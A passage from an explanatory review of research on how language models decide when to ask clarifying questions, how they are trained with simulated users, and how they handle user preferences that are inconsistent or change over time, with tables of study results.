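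Some changes to the instructions did not help. Spelling out the fields lowered Astra's accuracy on tasks about requirements from 91% to 90%. Reminding models that they could ask or relax when necessary made little difference. When the researchers gave the models four complete responses to choose from, Astra and Gemini improved, but Claude's unnecessary questions and changes rose from 89 to 174 in 540 tasks.

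Formatting also distorted a test in which models received a reply to their question and then had to finish the task. Astra completed 535 of 540 tasks and Gemini only 6. In 501 of the tasks, Gemini wrapped its first response in code-formatting markers, and the checking program rejected the response before sending a reply.

### When models assume instead

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They gave models ambiguous requests, such as a query about "senior" employees that could refer to age, rank or length of service. By default, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered at once.

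A simulated user held a short list of preferences that settled the meaning. If the model asked about something on the list, the user answered. If it asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement. If the model gave an answer that violated a preference, the user pointed out which one. Dutta and colleagues counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as faults, but gave less weight to irrelevant questions asked early.

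The table shows the average number of faults per conversation for GPT-5.4 on general knowledge questions. For the second row, the researchers prompted the model to clarify every ambiguity and assume nothing. They developed the third prompt by having an AI tool review 600 conversations for recurring mistakes.

| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with no faults |
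|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 31.8% |
| Clarify everything | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 24.6% |
| Improved prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39.5% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to clarify everything prevented about two-thirds of its wrong assumptions, but the model then asked nearly three repeated or irrelevant questions per conversation. The improved prompt also produced the most fault-free conversations on the other two sets of tasks, which involved databases and charts, but more than half of the conversations on every set still contained a fault.

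Different prompts may explain why the two studies appear to disagree. Li and colleagues told models what was missing and included two kinds of question among the four possible responses, whereas the default prompt in the other study did not mention ambiguity. Once the prompt told GPT-5.4 to clarify, it also asked too many questions, as models did in the earlier experiments on contradictory instructions.

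The studies also count different things as mistakes. Every request that Dutta and colleagues used had at least two interpretations with different answers, so none was like the flat that is best under either ranking. They count every wrong assumption as a fault, even though the user corrects it straight away. By the reasoning of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, guessing may be sensible when mistakes are so easily corrected. Without guidance, GPT-5.4's conversations were slightly shorter than with the improved prompt and about as accurate.

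Real people correct mistakes less reliably than simulated users do. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play a user who knows the missing facts. After a model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. These people were working from notes, and they might object more readily if the choice affected them, as with a flat they would have to live in. But a study whose simulated user always identifies the mistake probably makes guessing look safer than it is.

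### Incomplete preferences and contradictory ones

Both studies treat a person's reported preferences as incomplete but accurate. In the flat-sharing task, Resident 1 leaves out one comparison but ranks everything else correctly. Dutta and colleagues give their simulated user a fixed, consistent list of preferences. Neither study shows what a model does when preferences are inconsistent, as when a renter says that quiet matters most and then picks a loud flat.

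The rule for acting fails if we apply it directly to contradictory reports. Suppose the renter says one day that she prefers flat A to flat B, and the next day that she prefers B to A. No ranking is consistent with both statements, so Comp(P) is empty. Taken literally, the rule would then let the chatbot recommend any flat, because by mathematical convention every option passes when there are no rankings to check.

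The rule becomes useful again if the chatbot accepts that either statement could be wrong and considers both orders. If a third flat is quiet and close to her office, it may be her best option whichever statement is true, and the chatbot can recommend it without resolving the contradiction. If the best flat depends on which statement is true, the chatbot should ask. This would avoid many questions, but it doesn't reveal her stable preferences, and the chatbot may have to return to the contradiction if someone else takes the third flat.

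Asking would also have to work differently, because the kidney studies suggest that a hard question may need repeating. Dutta and colleagues count any repeated question as a fault, and they instruct the model in their improved prompt to accept every clarification as final. That is reasonable for a simulated user who can't be wrong about its own list. But a chatbot that followed the same instruction with the renter would keep her first answer about quiet and never ask why she chose the flat above the busy road.

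## Training models to ask: simulated conversations and simulated users

Prompting GPT-5.4 to clarify everything prevented many wrong assumptions but also produced many needless questions. Developers can instead train a model to ask good questions. This takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have another language model play the user. Unlike the renter, these simulated users normally work from a fixed list of preferences and answer truthfully.

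### Why questions lose when people compare single replies

In ordinary preference training, annotators read a conversation and rank several next replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this puts questions at a disadvantage, because annotators never see how the conversation continues after a question, while an answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess.

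Suppose 60% of the people who ask for "a quiet flat" mean no traffic noise and 40% mean no noise from neighbours. A chatbot can recommend a flat on a quiet street or ask which noise they mind. Most annotators will prefer the recommendation because it gives them what they want. If they compared the completed conversations instead, the recommendation would still satisfy only 60% of them, while the question could lead to a suitable flat for everyone.

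Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, but there is some evidence that preference training discourages questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The longer the model was trained, the less its use of clarifying questions matched people's (correlation −0.78). Training on example conversations had no detectable effect. The experiment doesn't show that comparing single replies was the cause. Newer models still rarely ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models typically answered more than 95% of the time, even though they could recognise ambiguous questions.

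### Scoring a question by the answers it makes possible

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to continue the conversation before scoring the reply. They used Google search queries to which different annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as belonging to a different simulated user. The method has four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
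2. Each simulated user replies to each question.
3. The model uses each reply to give that user a final answer.
4. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer is scored in the same way and wins ties.

The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. For comparison, they also trained it with scores from a reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table shows F1, which here falls when answers are wrong or missing.

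| Base model | Never asks | Always asks, before preference training | Trained on single-reply scores | Trained on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.4 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead clearly helped the models choose better questions. But every model in the last three columns always asked a question, so the table doesn't test whether single-reply scores make models ask less often. When the researchers let a Llama 2 model decide whether to ask, it asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Asking equally often at random scored 23.4.

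Some of the improvement may also come from hints, because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at an answer without stating it. Hints could explain why Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions rose from 28.2 without asking to 42.9 with the full method, although those questions had nothing to clarify. A real person who asks when a film came out can't give hints about the year because they don't know it.

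*STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model on simulated conversations whose questions made a well-informed final answer more likely. In CollabLLM (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues extended the approach to longer collaborations such as writing a document.

### Removing details from a profile

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) create training examples by taking apart a complete description of someone's preferences. They borrow the idea from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise.

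One profile describes a film fan who likes action and comedy, silly humour and Steven Spielberg, and has limited interest in animated musicals. A large model, Gemini 2.0, orders these details from general to specific and, for each one, writes a question that would reveal it. The program then removes the details one at a time, starting with the most specific: first musicals, then the director, then the humour, and so on until the profile is empty. Each removal gives a training example whose input is the remaining profile and whose correct output is the question about the missing detail. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns from these examples to start with an empty profile and ask about genres before directors.

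The researchers tested it on profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings on MovieLens. The model asked up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it assembled with the original. Training raised the word overlap between the two profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU. These gains show that the model learned to fill in this kind of profile, but not that its film recommendations improved or that the MovieLens users would have given the same answers.

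The scores also depended on which model played the user, so a poor score can reflect a poor simulated user. The researchers trained a second copy of Gemma for this role. The same questioner did better with it than with an untrained Gemini model, which sometimes failed to find the answer in the profile.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues mention that noise can also mean inserting or replacing words, but they only delete words. Deletion teaches a model to notice missing information. Replacement would be closer to the renter's problem, because some of the profile would be wrong and the model would have to question things the user had apparently already said.

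Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, also hide information from the model, but they reward it for asking questions instead of giving it examples to copy. A question earns a point if the simulated user needs a hidden sentence to answer it. On professional writing tasks, this training raised the share of requirements met from 0.50 to 0.65, while training on invented example conversations lowered it to 0.46.

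### Setting the cost of a question at the time of use

A driver using a voice assistant may prefer a short question to a long list, while someone in a hurry may prefer a guess. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train one model to adapt to both. The prompt states two costs, and the reward for a conversation is:

R = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the final answer

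Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. Suppose a query has two meanings, one of them 80% likely, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time once it knows which is meant. Guessing the more likely meaning scores 64. Asking first scores 80, and so does answering both meanings, but answering both takes 12 words instead of 2.

| Costs | Guess | Ask | Answer both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions free, words expensive (α = 0, β = 5) | 54 | **70** | 20 |
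| Questions expensive, words cheap (α = 20, β = 0.1) | 63.8 | 59.8 | **78.8** |
| Both expensive (α = 20, β = 5) | **54** | 50 | 20 |

To train the model, Berant and colleagues had two copies of Gemma 2 play the user and the assistant in many conversations with different costs. A lucky guess can earn a high reward, so they found which kind of response did best on average across all the meanings of a query. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations of that kind and repeated the whole process three times.

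On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model's accuracy was 65.7, compared with 62.7 for always asking and 52.3 for always guessing. It asked in only 43% of those conversations. On general knowledge questions, it asked 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was 20 points per question. It adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the instructions, asked more often as the penalty increased.

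The model's individual decisions were less reliable than these averages suggest. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed the best response to a general knowledge question, the model made the right change 45% of the time. About half of the changes it made were right.

A renter who is tired of questions could raise α to be asked fewer, but the model has no setting for how far to trust her answers. If she often contradicts herself, asking fewer questions won't necessarily help, because the model may need to ask several about quiet and none about the kitchen.

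### Learning to clarify before the user loses patience

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, train Qwen3-8B to make good use of a few questions. They start with detailed descriptions of photographs and hide 1 to 15 details from each. A language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B then questions a simulated user who has the full description but never volunteers anything, and writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

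The assistant attempts each request 32 times, and training favours the attempts that score above average. If the assistant can guess a detail without asking, most attempts will include that detail, so guessing it earns little credit. This approximates rewarding questions for their value of information.

In training, the assistant asked one question per hidden detail. With 78 new descriptions and a patient simulated user, it recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the training had improved its questions, not its guesses. But when it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered less.

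The researchers also trained a version with impatient users, who stopped answering at a random point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did slightly worse than the version trained with patient users, even when both faced impatient users, recovering 66% of details compared with 69%.

They then tested the patient-trained version with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

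| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one made from the person's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both gains are small, but the trained assistant's is nearly twice as large. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, because the questions and answers were longer.

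This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real people. However, the participants were reporting what was in a photograph they could look at throughout, and its contents stay the same however someone asks about them. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate tasks when their preferences are uncertain or still developing, and that their study doesn't cover these cases.

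### What truthful simulated users fail to teach

All these methods give the simulated user something fixed to report, whether an expected answer, an intended meaning, a film profile or a description of a photograph. Training on such users doesn't reward a model for checking the user's answers.

Suppose the renter's chatbot has three questions left and has to determine whether she needs quiet, a balcony and a bath. Without asking, it would guess each correctly half the time. A correct answer is worth 10 points for quiet and 1 point for each of the others. The chatbot could ask about each feature once, or ask about quiet three times and use the majority answer.

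| Plan | Her answers are always right | Her answers are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about each feature once | 12 | 8.4 |
| Ask about quiet three times | 11 | 8.8 |

The first plan scores higher with a truthful simulated user, so training with one would favour it, but the second plan is slightly better with the less reliable renter, provided her mistakes are independent. More importantly, a truthful simulated user never contradicts herself, so the chatbot can't learn from her what to ask about a contradiction.

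Some newer simulated users are less cooperative. The one in *MIMESIS* (2026) learns 13 realistic behaviours, including changing its requirements step by step and not cooperating with clarifying questions. For one test in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the researchers told a simulated user to contradict its profile and change its answers between turns. That tests whether a system can cope with bad information, but real inconsistency has more of a pattern. In the kidney studies, people mostly reversed their choices when the decision was close, and in the betting experiments their answers shifted with the form of the question.

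### How the choice of simulated user affects real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The rest of the training was the same, including the two language models that scored the conversations.

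In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose the reply they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and beat the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

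A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed the difference. The next table shows the language-model judges' average scores, out of 100.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with realistic user |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Realistic user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Using a larger language model to role-play the user did not clearly improve the assistant on a benchmark of real requests, although giving the role-played user varied personalities helped. A larger version of the realistic user did produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

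Training with a role-playing user did help real people in the photograph study, probably because of the task. Recovering a hidden detail has a right answer. Mathematics and coding problems also tend to have right answers, and on Suh and colleagues' benchmark the two kinds of simulated user made no significant difference to them. The largest gaps were in creative writing, role-play and editing, where more depends on what the user wants.

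Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, not how well the assistants asked questions or inferred preferences. Their participants compared single replies, a method that Zhang and colleagues think puts questions at a disadvantage. The realistic simulated user wrote more like a person but still pursued one fixed goal throughout each conversation. The study shows that the simulated user's realism matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency.

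### Language models' own inconsistency

Simulated users are not perfectly consistent either. They can repeat what is in their profile, but may have to infer preferences it doesn't state. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, do this coherently. They gave each model a short description of a person, such as someone who is looking for a flat and cares most about space, and asked two kinds of question about what that person would pay.

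The first kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for one flat. The second gave the rents of two flats and asked how much the second flat's rent would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $2,000 for flat A, which costs $1,800, and up to $2,600 for flat B, which costs $2,200. Flat A is then worth $200 more to the person than its rent, and flat B $400 more, so the model should also estimate that flat B's rent would have to rise by $200. If it estimates $50, no single set of utilities fits all its answers.

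Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation explains little of what they found. None of the six models was consistent across flights, flats and hotels. Even the best-fitting utilities differed from the average answers by about 2–6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19–45% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave detectably different results in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2–13% of comparisons, they clearly favoured different options, a pattern much like the preference reversals in the betting experiments.

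The resemblance doesn't make these models good stand-ins for inconsistent people. Ford and colleagues had no human data, so they couldn't tell whether people would contradict themselves in the same places or by the same amounts. They also asked each question separately, whereas a simulated user has access to its earlier answers. Still, a developer who uses a language model to fill gaps in a profile may be training an assistant on contradictions that nobody intended and no real person would produce.

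### Testing whether the training carries over

Training on consistent simulated users can teach a model to find out what someone has left unsaid, and the photograph study shows that this can help real people. But there is little reason to expect it to teach a model what to do when answers conflict, because the training excludes such conflicts by design and doesn't reward the model for resolving them. None of these studies tested this directly, though it could be tested in an experiment.

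Researchers could train three copies of one assistant to help people find a flat, each with a different simulated renter:

- **Consistent:** she always answers according to fixed weights for rent, quiet and travel time.
- **Careless:** she has the same weights but makes random mistakes, mostly on close calls.
- **Patterned:** she also has conditions that she mentions only if asked, and her answers shift with the form of the question.

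An ordinary program should decide each answer and leave only the wording to a language model, to avoid the unintended contradictions that Ford and colleagues found. The researchers could use real people's repeated answers to estimate how often the second and third renters should contradict themselves. All three assistants would be allowed the same number of questions and rewarded according to the recommended flat's utility under the hidden weights.

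The test would use real people looking for a flat. They would first make the same set of choices twice, a week apart and in two formats, to show how consistent they are. Each would then talk to one of the three assistants, chosen at random. Two weeks later they would choose between new pairs of flats, and the researchers would check how many of those choices the assistant had predicted. A fourth group would make all these choices without talking to an assistant, to show whether the conversations changed people's choices. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in correct predictions would take about 1,250 choices per group if the choices were independent, and more in practice because each person makes several.

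The most important comparison is how well the three assistants predict the choices of the people who contradicted themselves most. If the assistant trained with the consistent renter does as well as the other two, consistent simulated users are good enough. If training with the careless renter works as well as training with the patterned one, developers only need to add random mistakes to their simulated users. If training with the patterned renter works best in simulation but not with real people, the renter's patterns probably don't match those of real people.

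Even the patterned renter has hidden weights that determine which flat is best for her. A real renter who is torn between quiet and a short journey may have no such weights, which would leave the researchers with nothing to base the reward on.

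## Preferences that form or change during the conversation: AcCoRD and CLIPR

Most simulated users in the training studies know what they want when the conversation starts, and their preferences don't change during it. Real people often find out what they want by looking at the options, and sometimes they change their minds. The AcCoRD benchmark, from *ACCORD* (2026), includes some preferences that appear only partway through the conversation. CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, keeps a short list of rules about a user and determines when new evidence should change them.

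### One shopper, four kinds of preference

In one AcCoRD scenario, a shopper has switched to a plant-based diet and wants a protein powder for smoothies. A language model plays the shopper, with instructions that contain four kinds of preference:

- **Unstated:** The powder must be dairy-free and gluten-free and cost no more than $45. The shopper mentions these requirements only if the assistant asks, and each one it misses scores 0.
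- **Flexible:** The shopper would like a powder without genetically modified ingredients, but one that contains them still scores 0.4 out of 1 on this point.
- **Impossible to satisfy:** The shopper wants strawberry, which isn't available. Once the assistant explains this, the shopper settles for vanilla, which scores 1.
- **Triggered:** The shopper wants a 19-serving tub, but brings this up only if the assistant mentions that size.

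Suppose the assistant buys a $40 vanilla powder that is dairy-free and gluten-free but contains genetically modified ingredients and comes in a 30-serving tub. The powder scores 4.4 out of 6, or 0.73.

A better example of a triggered preference involves a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes. Asking what features the runner wants can't reveal a preference for plates, because the runner doesn't have one yet. The assistant first has to let the runner know that plates exist, by mentioning a shoe that has them or perhaps by asking "Would you like carbon-fibre plates?"

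The simulated shopper, by contrast, has the 19-serving preference from the start but hides it. AcCoRD therefore tests whether an assistant mentions the right detail, but not how a preference forms or whether it lasts. A real shopper might want something on first hearing about it and lose interest by the next day.

Some evidence suggests that real people need this kind of help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any stated preference as a success and didn't check whether people still held it later.

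### How the models did

AcCoRD has 100 shopping scenarios, set in a simulated shop with over a million products, and 100 travel scenarios with two to four bookings each. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 also simulated the users.

The table shows average scores with the standard prompt, counting only the conversations in which the model completed the task.

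| Kind of preference | Shopping, Claude | Shopping, all five models | Travel, Claude | Travel, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.80 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.88 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Impossible to satisfy | 0.82 | 0.61–0.82 | 0.61 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.65 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scores for flexible preferences look high partly because a miss still gets partial credit. If a miss in the travel scenarios earns 0.5 on average, Claude's 0.93 means it satisfied about 86% of these preferences, a slightly smaller share than for the unstated ones.

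Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, although there were only about 35 of them. The researchers also call them the hardest in travel, but Claude and DeepSeek did worse on impossible ones there. Luck may explain the difference, because a booking gets credit for satisfying a triggered preference even if the assistant never mentioned it, and each travel booking had only about 14 options. Lucky guesses were less likely for impossible preferences because the researchers added a decoy that met every requirement except the fallback.

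The simulated users caused some of the failures. When an assistant mentioned the right detail, GPT-5.1, which played the user, revealed the triggered preference only 75–78% of the time, but that alone can't explain a score of 0.23.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, satisfied every preference in 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. Satisfying every preference is a demanding standard, because an assistant that satisfied each of five preferences 76% of the time, independently, would satisfy all five only 25% of the time.

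The researchers also tried a prompt that made the model declare, before each step, whether it was uncertain about a relevant preference. It had to message the user if it was uncertain and act otherwise. Claude then sent more messages (7.5 per travel scenario instead of 4.5), but its overall scores barely changed, and it still satisfied every preference less than 30% of the time. DeepSeek asked so many questions that it completed only 57% of the travel tasks, down from 100%. A model has little reason to report uncertainty about a preference the user hasn't formed yet, though it can do so for an existing one, such as a budget it hasn't asked about.

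AcCoRD's published scores don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest later results come from a similar benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Its simulated shoppers become aware of most of their preferences only after a suitable question, example or explanation. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference at the start, but shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation.

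### How CLIPR changes a rule

An assistant that talks to the same person for months also has to decide which preferences to keep. CLIPR stores them as rules in ordinary language and updates them in four steps:

1. **Write the first rules.** CLIPR looks through about ten example requests for features that distinguish the options, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks the user about these features and turns the answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold".
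2. **Watch for a drop in accuracy.** CLIPR makes choices for the user, who accepts each one or names the option they wanted. At regular intervals, it compares its latest accuracy with its average so far. It investigates if the latest figure is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average.
3. **Ask about the failures.** A language model decides whether the failures are worth examining, writes a question for the user, and proposes new rules if the answer calls for them.
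4. **Test the new rules.** CLIPR applies them to the choices it has made since the rules last changed. It adopts them only if they would have got at least as many right as the current rules.

Suppose CLIPR's accuracy in five batches of choices is 80%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 60%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is 11 points, so anything below about 64% triggers an investigation, and the fifth batch does. But suppose the investigation changes nothing and the sixth batch is also 60%. The two bad batches have lowered the threshold to 58%, so CLIPR doesn't investigate again, even though the drop in accuracy has lasted.

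The test in step 4 also favours old preferences, so CLIPR is better at preserving a stable preference than at detecting a change. Suppose someone asks for 30 cold drinks, then decides they prefer hot ones and asks for 10 of those. Over all 40 requests, "serve drinks cold" is right 30 times and "serve drinks hot" only 10 times, so CLIPR rejects the rule that is now correct. The researchers say they assume stable preferences and designed the updates to correct mistakes in the first interview, "not preference drift".

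### CLIPR's results and the contradictory user

The researchers tested CLIPR on three sets of ambiguous household requests, using simulated users with fixed preferences. The table shows accuracy averaged over four language models. CIPHER is an earlier method that infers preferences from each correction, and GATE makes its choices from the interview transcript.

| Task | No information | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
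|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching items | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR predicted choices better than GATE on familiar kinds of kitchen requests (84.0% compared with 69.5%) and about equally well on less familiar kinds (87.3% compared with 85.3%).

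The researchers also tested CLIPR with the simulated user that contradicts its own profile. The user's answers to follow-up questions, some as vague as "It depends on my mood", led CLIPR to propose 33 rule changes across the three tasks, and step 4 rejected 25 of them. Accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with step 4 than without it. A wrong rule could still get through if it concerned something that hadn't come up yet, because it would then tie with the current rules.

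This user was unreliable only when answering questions. The record of which choices were right still came from its true preferences, so CLIPR could check the misleading answers against accurate data. An inconsistent real person may also accept the wrong drink or reject the right one, and step 4 would then test rules against a faulty record.

### Updating quickly or slowly

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) shows how keeping old preferences too long hurts an agent's performance. Simulated users gave instructions to a household robot, and their preferences changed partway through. One version of the robot could ask questions before acting but couldn't learn from corrections. It stopped asking once its notes seemed complete, and after the change its success rate fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of a robot with no memory. A version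 that also learned from corrections scored 70.5% before the change and 68.8% after it.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a system that updates after the first correction makes at most one mistake per change of preference, if the user's requests are otherwise unambiguous. But the proof assumes that every correction is right. Suppose the renter's chatbot repeatedly chooses between quiet and central flats, and 10% of her replies are random errors. A fast chatbot follows her latest reply, while a slow one switches only after two contrary replies in a row.

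| In 100 choices | Mistakes by the fast chatbot | Mistakes by the slow chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference changes once | About 11 | About 4 |
| Her preference changes every five choices | About 26 | About 43 |

The chatbot that updates quickly also updates on her mistakes, while the one that updates slowly takes longer to adjust when her preferences really change. Which is better depends on how often she makes mistakes and how often she changes her mind, and the chatbot doesn't have either rate at the start.

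A system can improve on both by using more than the order of the replies. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) compared ways of updating an assistant's memory in artificial conversations. Some contained real changes of preference, and others contained sarcasm, typos or weak hints that should not have changed the memory.

| Memory system | Real changes followed | False changes stored |
|---|---|---|
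| Favours recent messages | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces whatever a new message contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE stores lasting values, contextual preferences and passing goals separately, and reduces their weights at different rates. After nine days without a mention, a lasting value keeps 91% of its weight, a contextual preference 41% and a passing goal 1%, before other adjustments. CAPTURE replaces a lasting value only after repeated evidence. If a claim is doubtful, it can ask the user or set the claim aside for about two weeks to see whether other evidence supports it.

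A system can also narrow a preference instead of replacing it, so that "she wants quiet" becomes "she wants quiet when she works from home". When a preference changed with the context, CAPTURE narrowed it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the system that replaces contradicted records. However, CAPTURE had learned from conversations made by the same generator as the test. On *HorizonBench*, which other researchers built, CAPTURE followed changes about as well as the system that favours recent messages, but resolved contradictions better.

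### What should count as a change of mind

When a user repeats a preference, that is good evidence that it wasn't a slip. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) likewise treats a brief burst of interest as temporary unless later behaviour reinforces it. But repetition can't rule out that the preference depends on an unstated condition or on the form of the question. Language models also make little use of repetition. In *HorizonBench*, models were often no better at identifying a user's new preference when it appeared more often than the old one in the conversation history.

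How a user words a preference can be more informative than how often she repeats it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns from corrections to a coding assistant. It treats "from now on, be more detailed" as a lasting change, but applies a temporary exception only to the current conversation. The user's reason can also help show whether a change will last. If the renter says she visited the loud flat and slept well there, she has probably changed her mind about noise, but if she says she was in a hurry, she probably hasn't. The chatbot should therefore ask why she chose the flat, without suggesting an answer.

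A new fact, such as a new job, is weaker evidence that a preference has changed than it seems. For *HorizonBench*, 160 people rated preferences that they thought a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure is 45.7% with a two-point threshold and 6.6% with a four-point threshold. Some of this movement is probably noise. *HorizonBench* left cancelled events out of the calculation, although they could have shown how much ratings move when the event doesn't happen.

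Most events, then, did not bring large changes, so a new fact is a better reason to ask about a preference than to change it. If the renter mentions that her job is going remote, the chatbot could ask whether quiet will matter more to her now. It may have to ask right away, because a memory system can easily miss the link between the event and the preference later. In *HorizonBench*, a standard keyword search for a preference found the conversation about the relevant event slightly less often than random selection would have, because that conversation never mentioned the preference.

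The chatbot can also follow a request without changing its record. When the renter picks the flat above the busy road, the chatbot can show her similar flats that evening and keep her remark about quiet on file. If she keeps choosing loud flats the following week, it can ask whether quiet still matters to her before deleting anything.

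## Interviewing people about values rather than choices: Moral Graph Elicitation

If the chatbot asks the renter whether quiet still matters to her, a yes doesn't reveal what she means by quiet or why she cares about it. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest asking people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. The renter might say that she checks whether the bedroom faces the street and looks for a corner where she could read all evening. She may care about the bedroom's position only because it affects her sleep, but value the reading corner for its own sake.

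In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people in this way, and participants then judge which of the collected values are wiser. The researchers designed it to find shared values that could guide a chatbot such as ChatGPT, not to sort out one person's contradictions. But it tries to record the values behind people's preferences, whereas most of the systems described so far learn preferences between options.

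### From a slogan to a values card

On a values card, Klingefjord and colleagues list the things that a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well, under a title and a short summary. Few people describe their values like this without help. They usually offer goals, rules or slogans, so the interviewer, a version of GPT-4, has four ways to move them on:

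- Ask what they pay attention to when they choose by this value.
- Ask what good thing a rule or slogan is there to protect.
- Ask for a time in their own life when they lived by the value.
- Ask about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.

The researchers published one interview in full. The question was how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder. This is a hard case because a language model had rated that reply the most ideological of all first replies to the question.

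The chatbot asked for a personal experience, but the participant quoted the commandment against killing. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and "more concerned about myself". She said her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she attends to in such moments, she mentioned how others would feel, how scared she had been, and the consequences she hadn't fully considered. She added that these things help only if she remembers to look to the Bible. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

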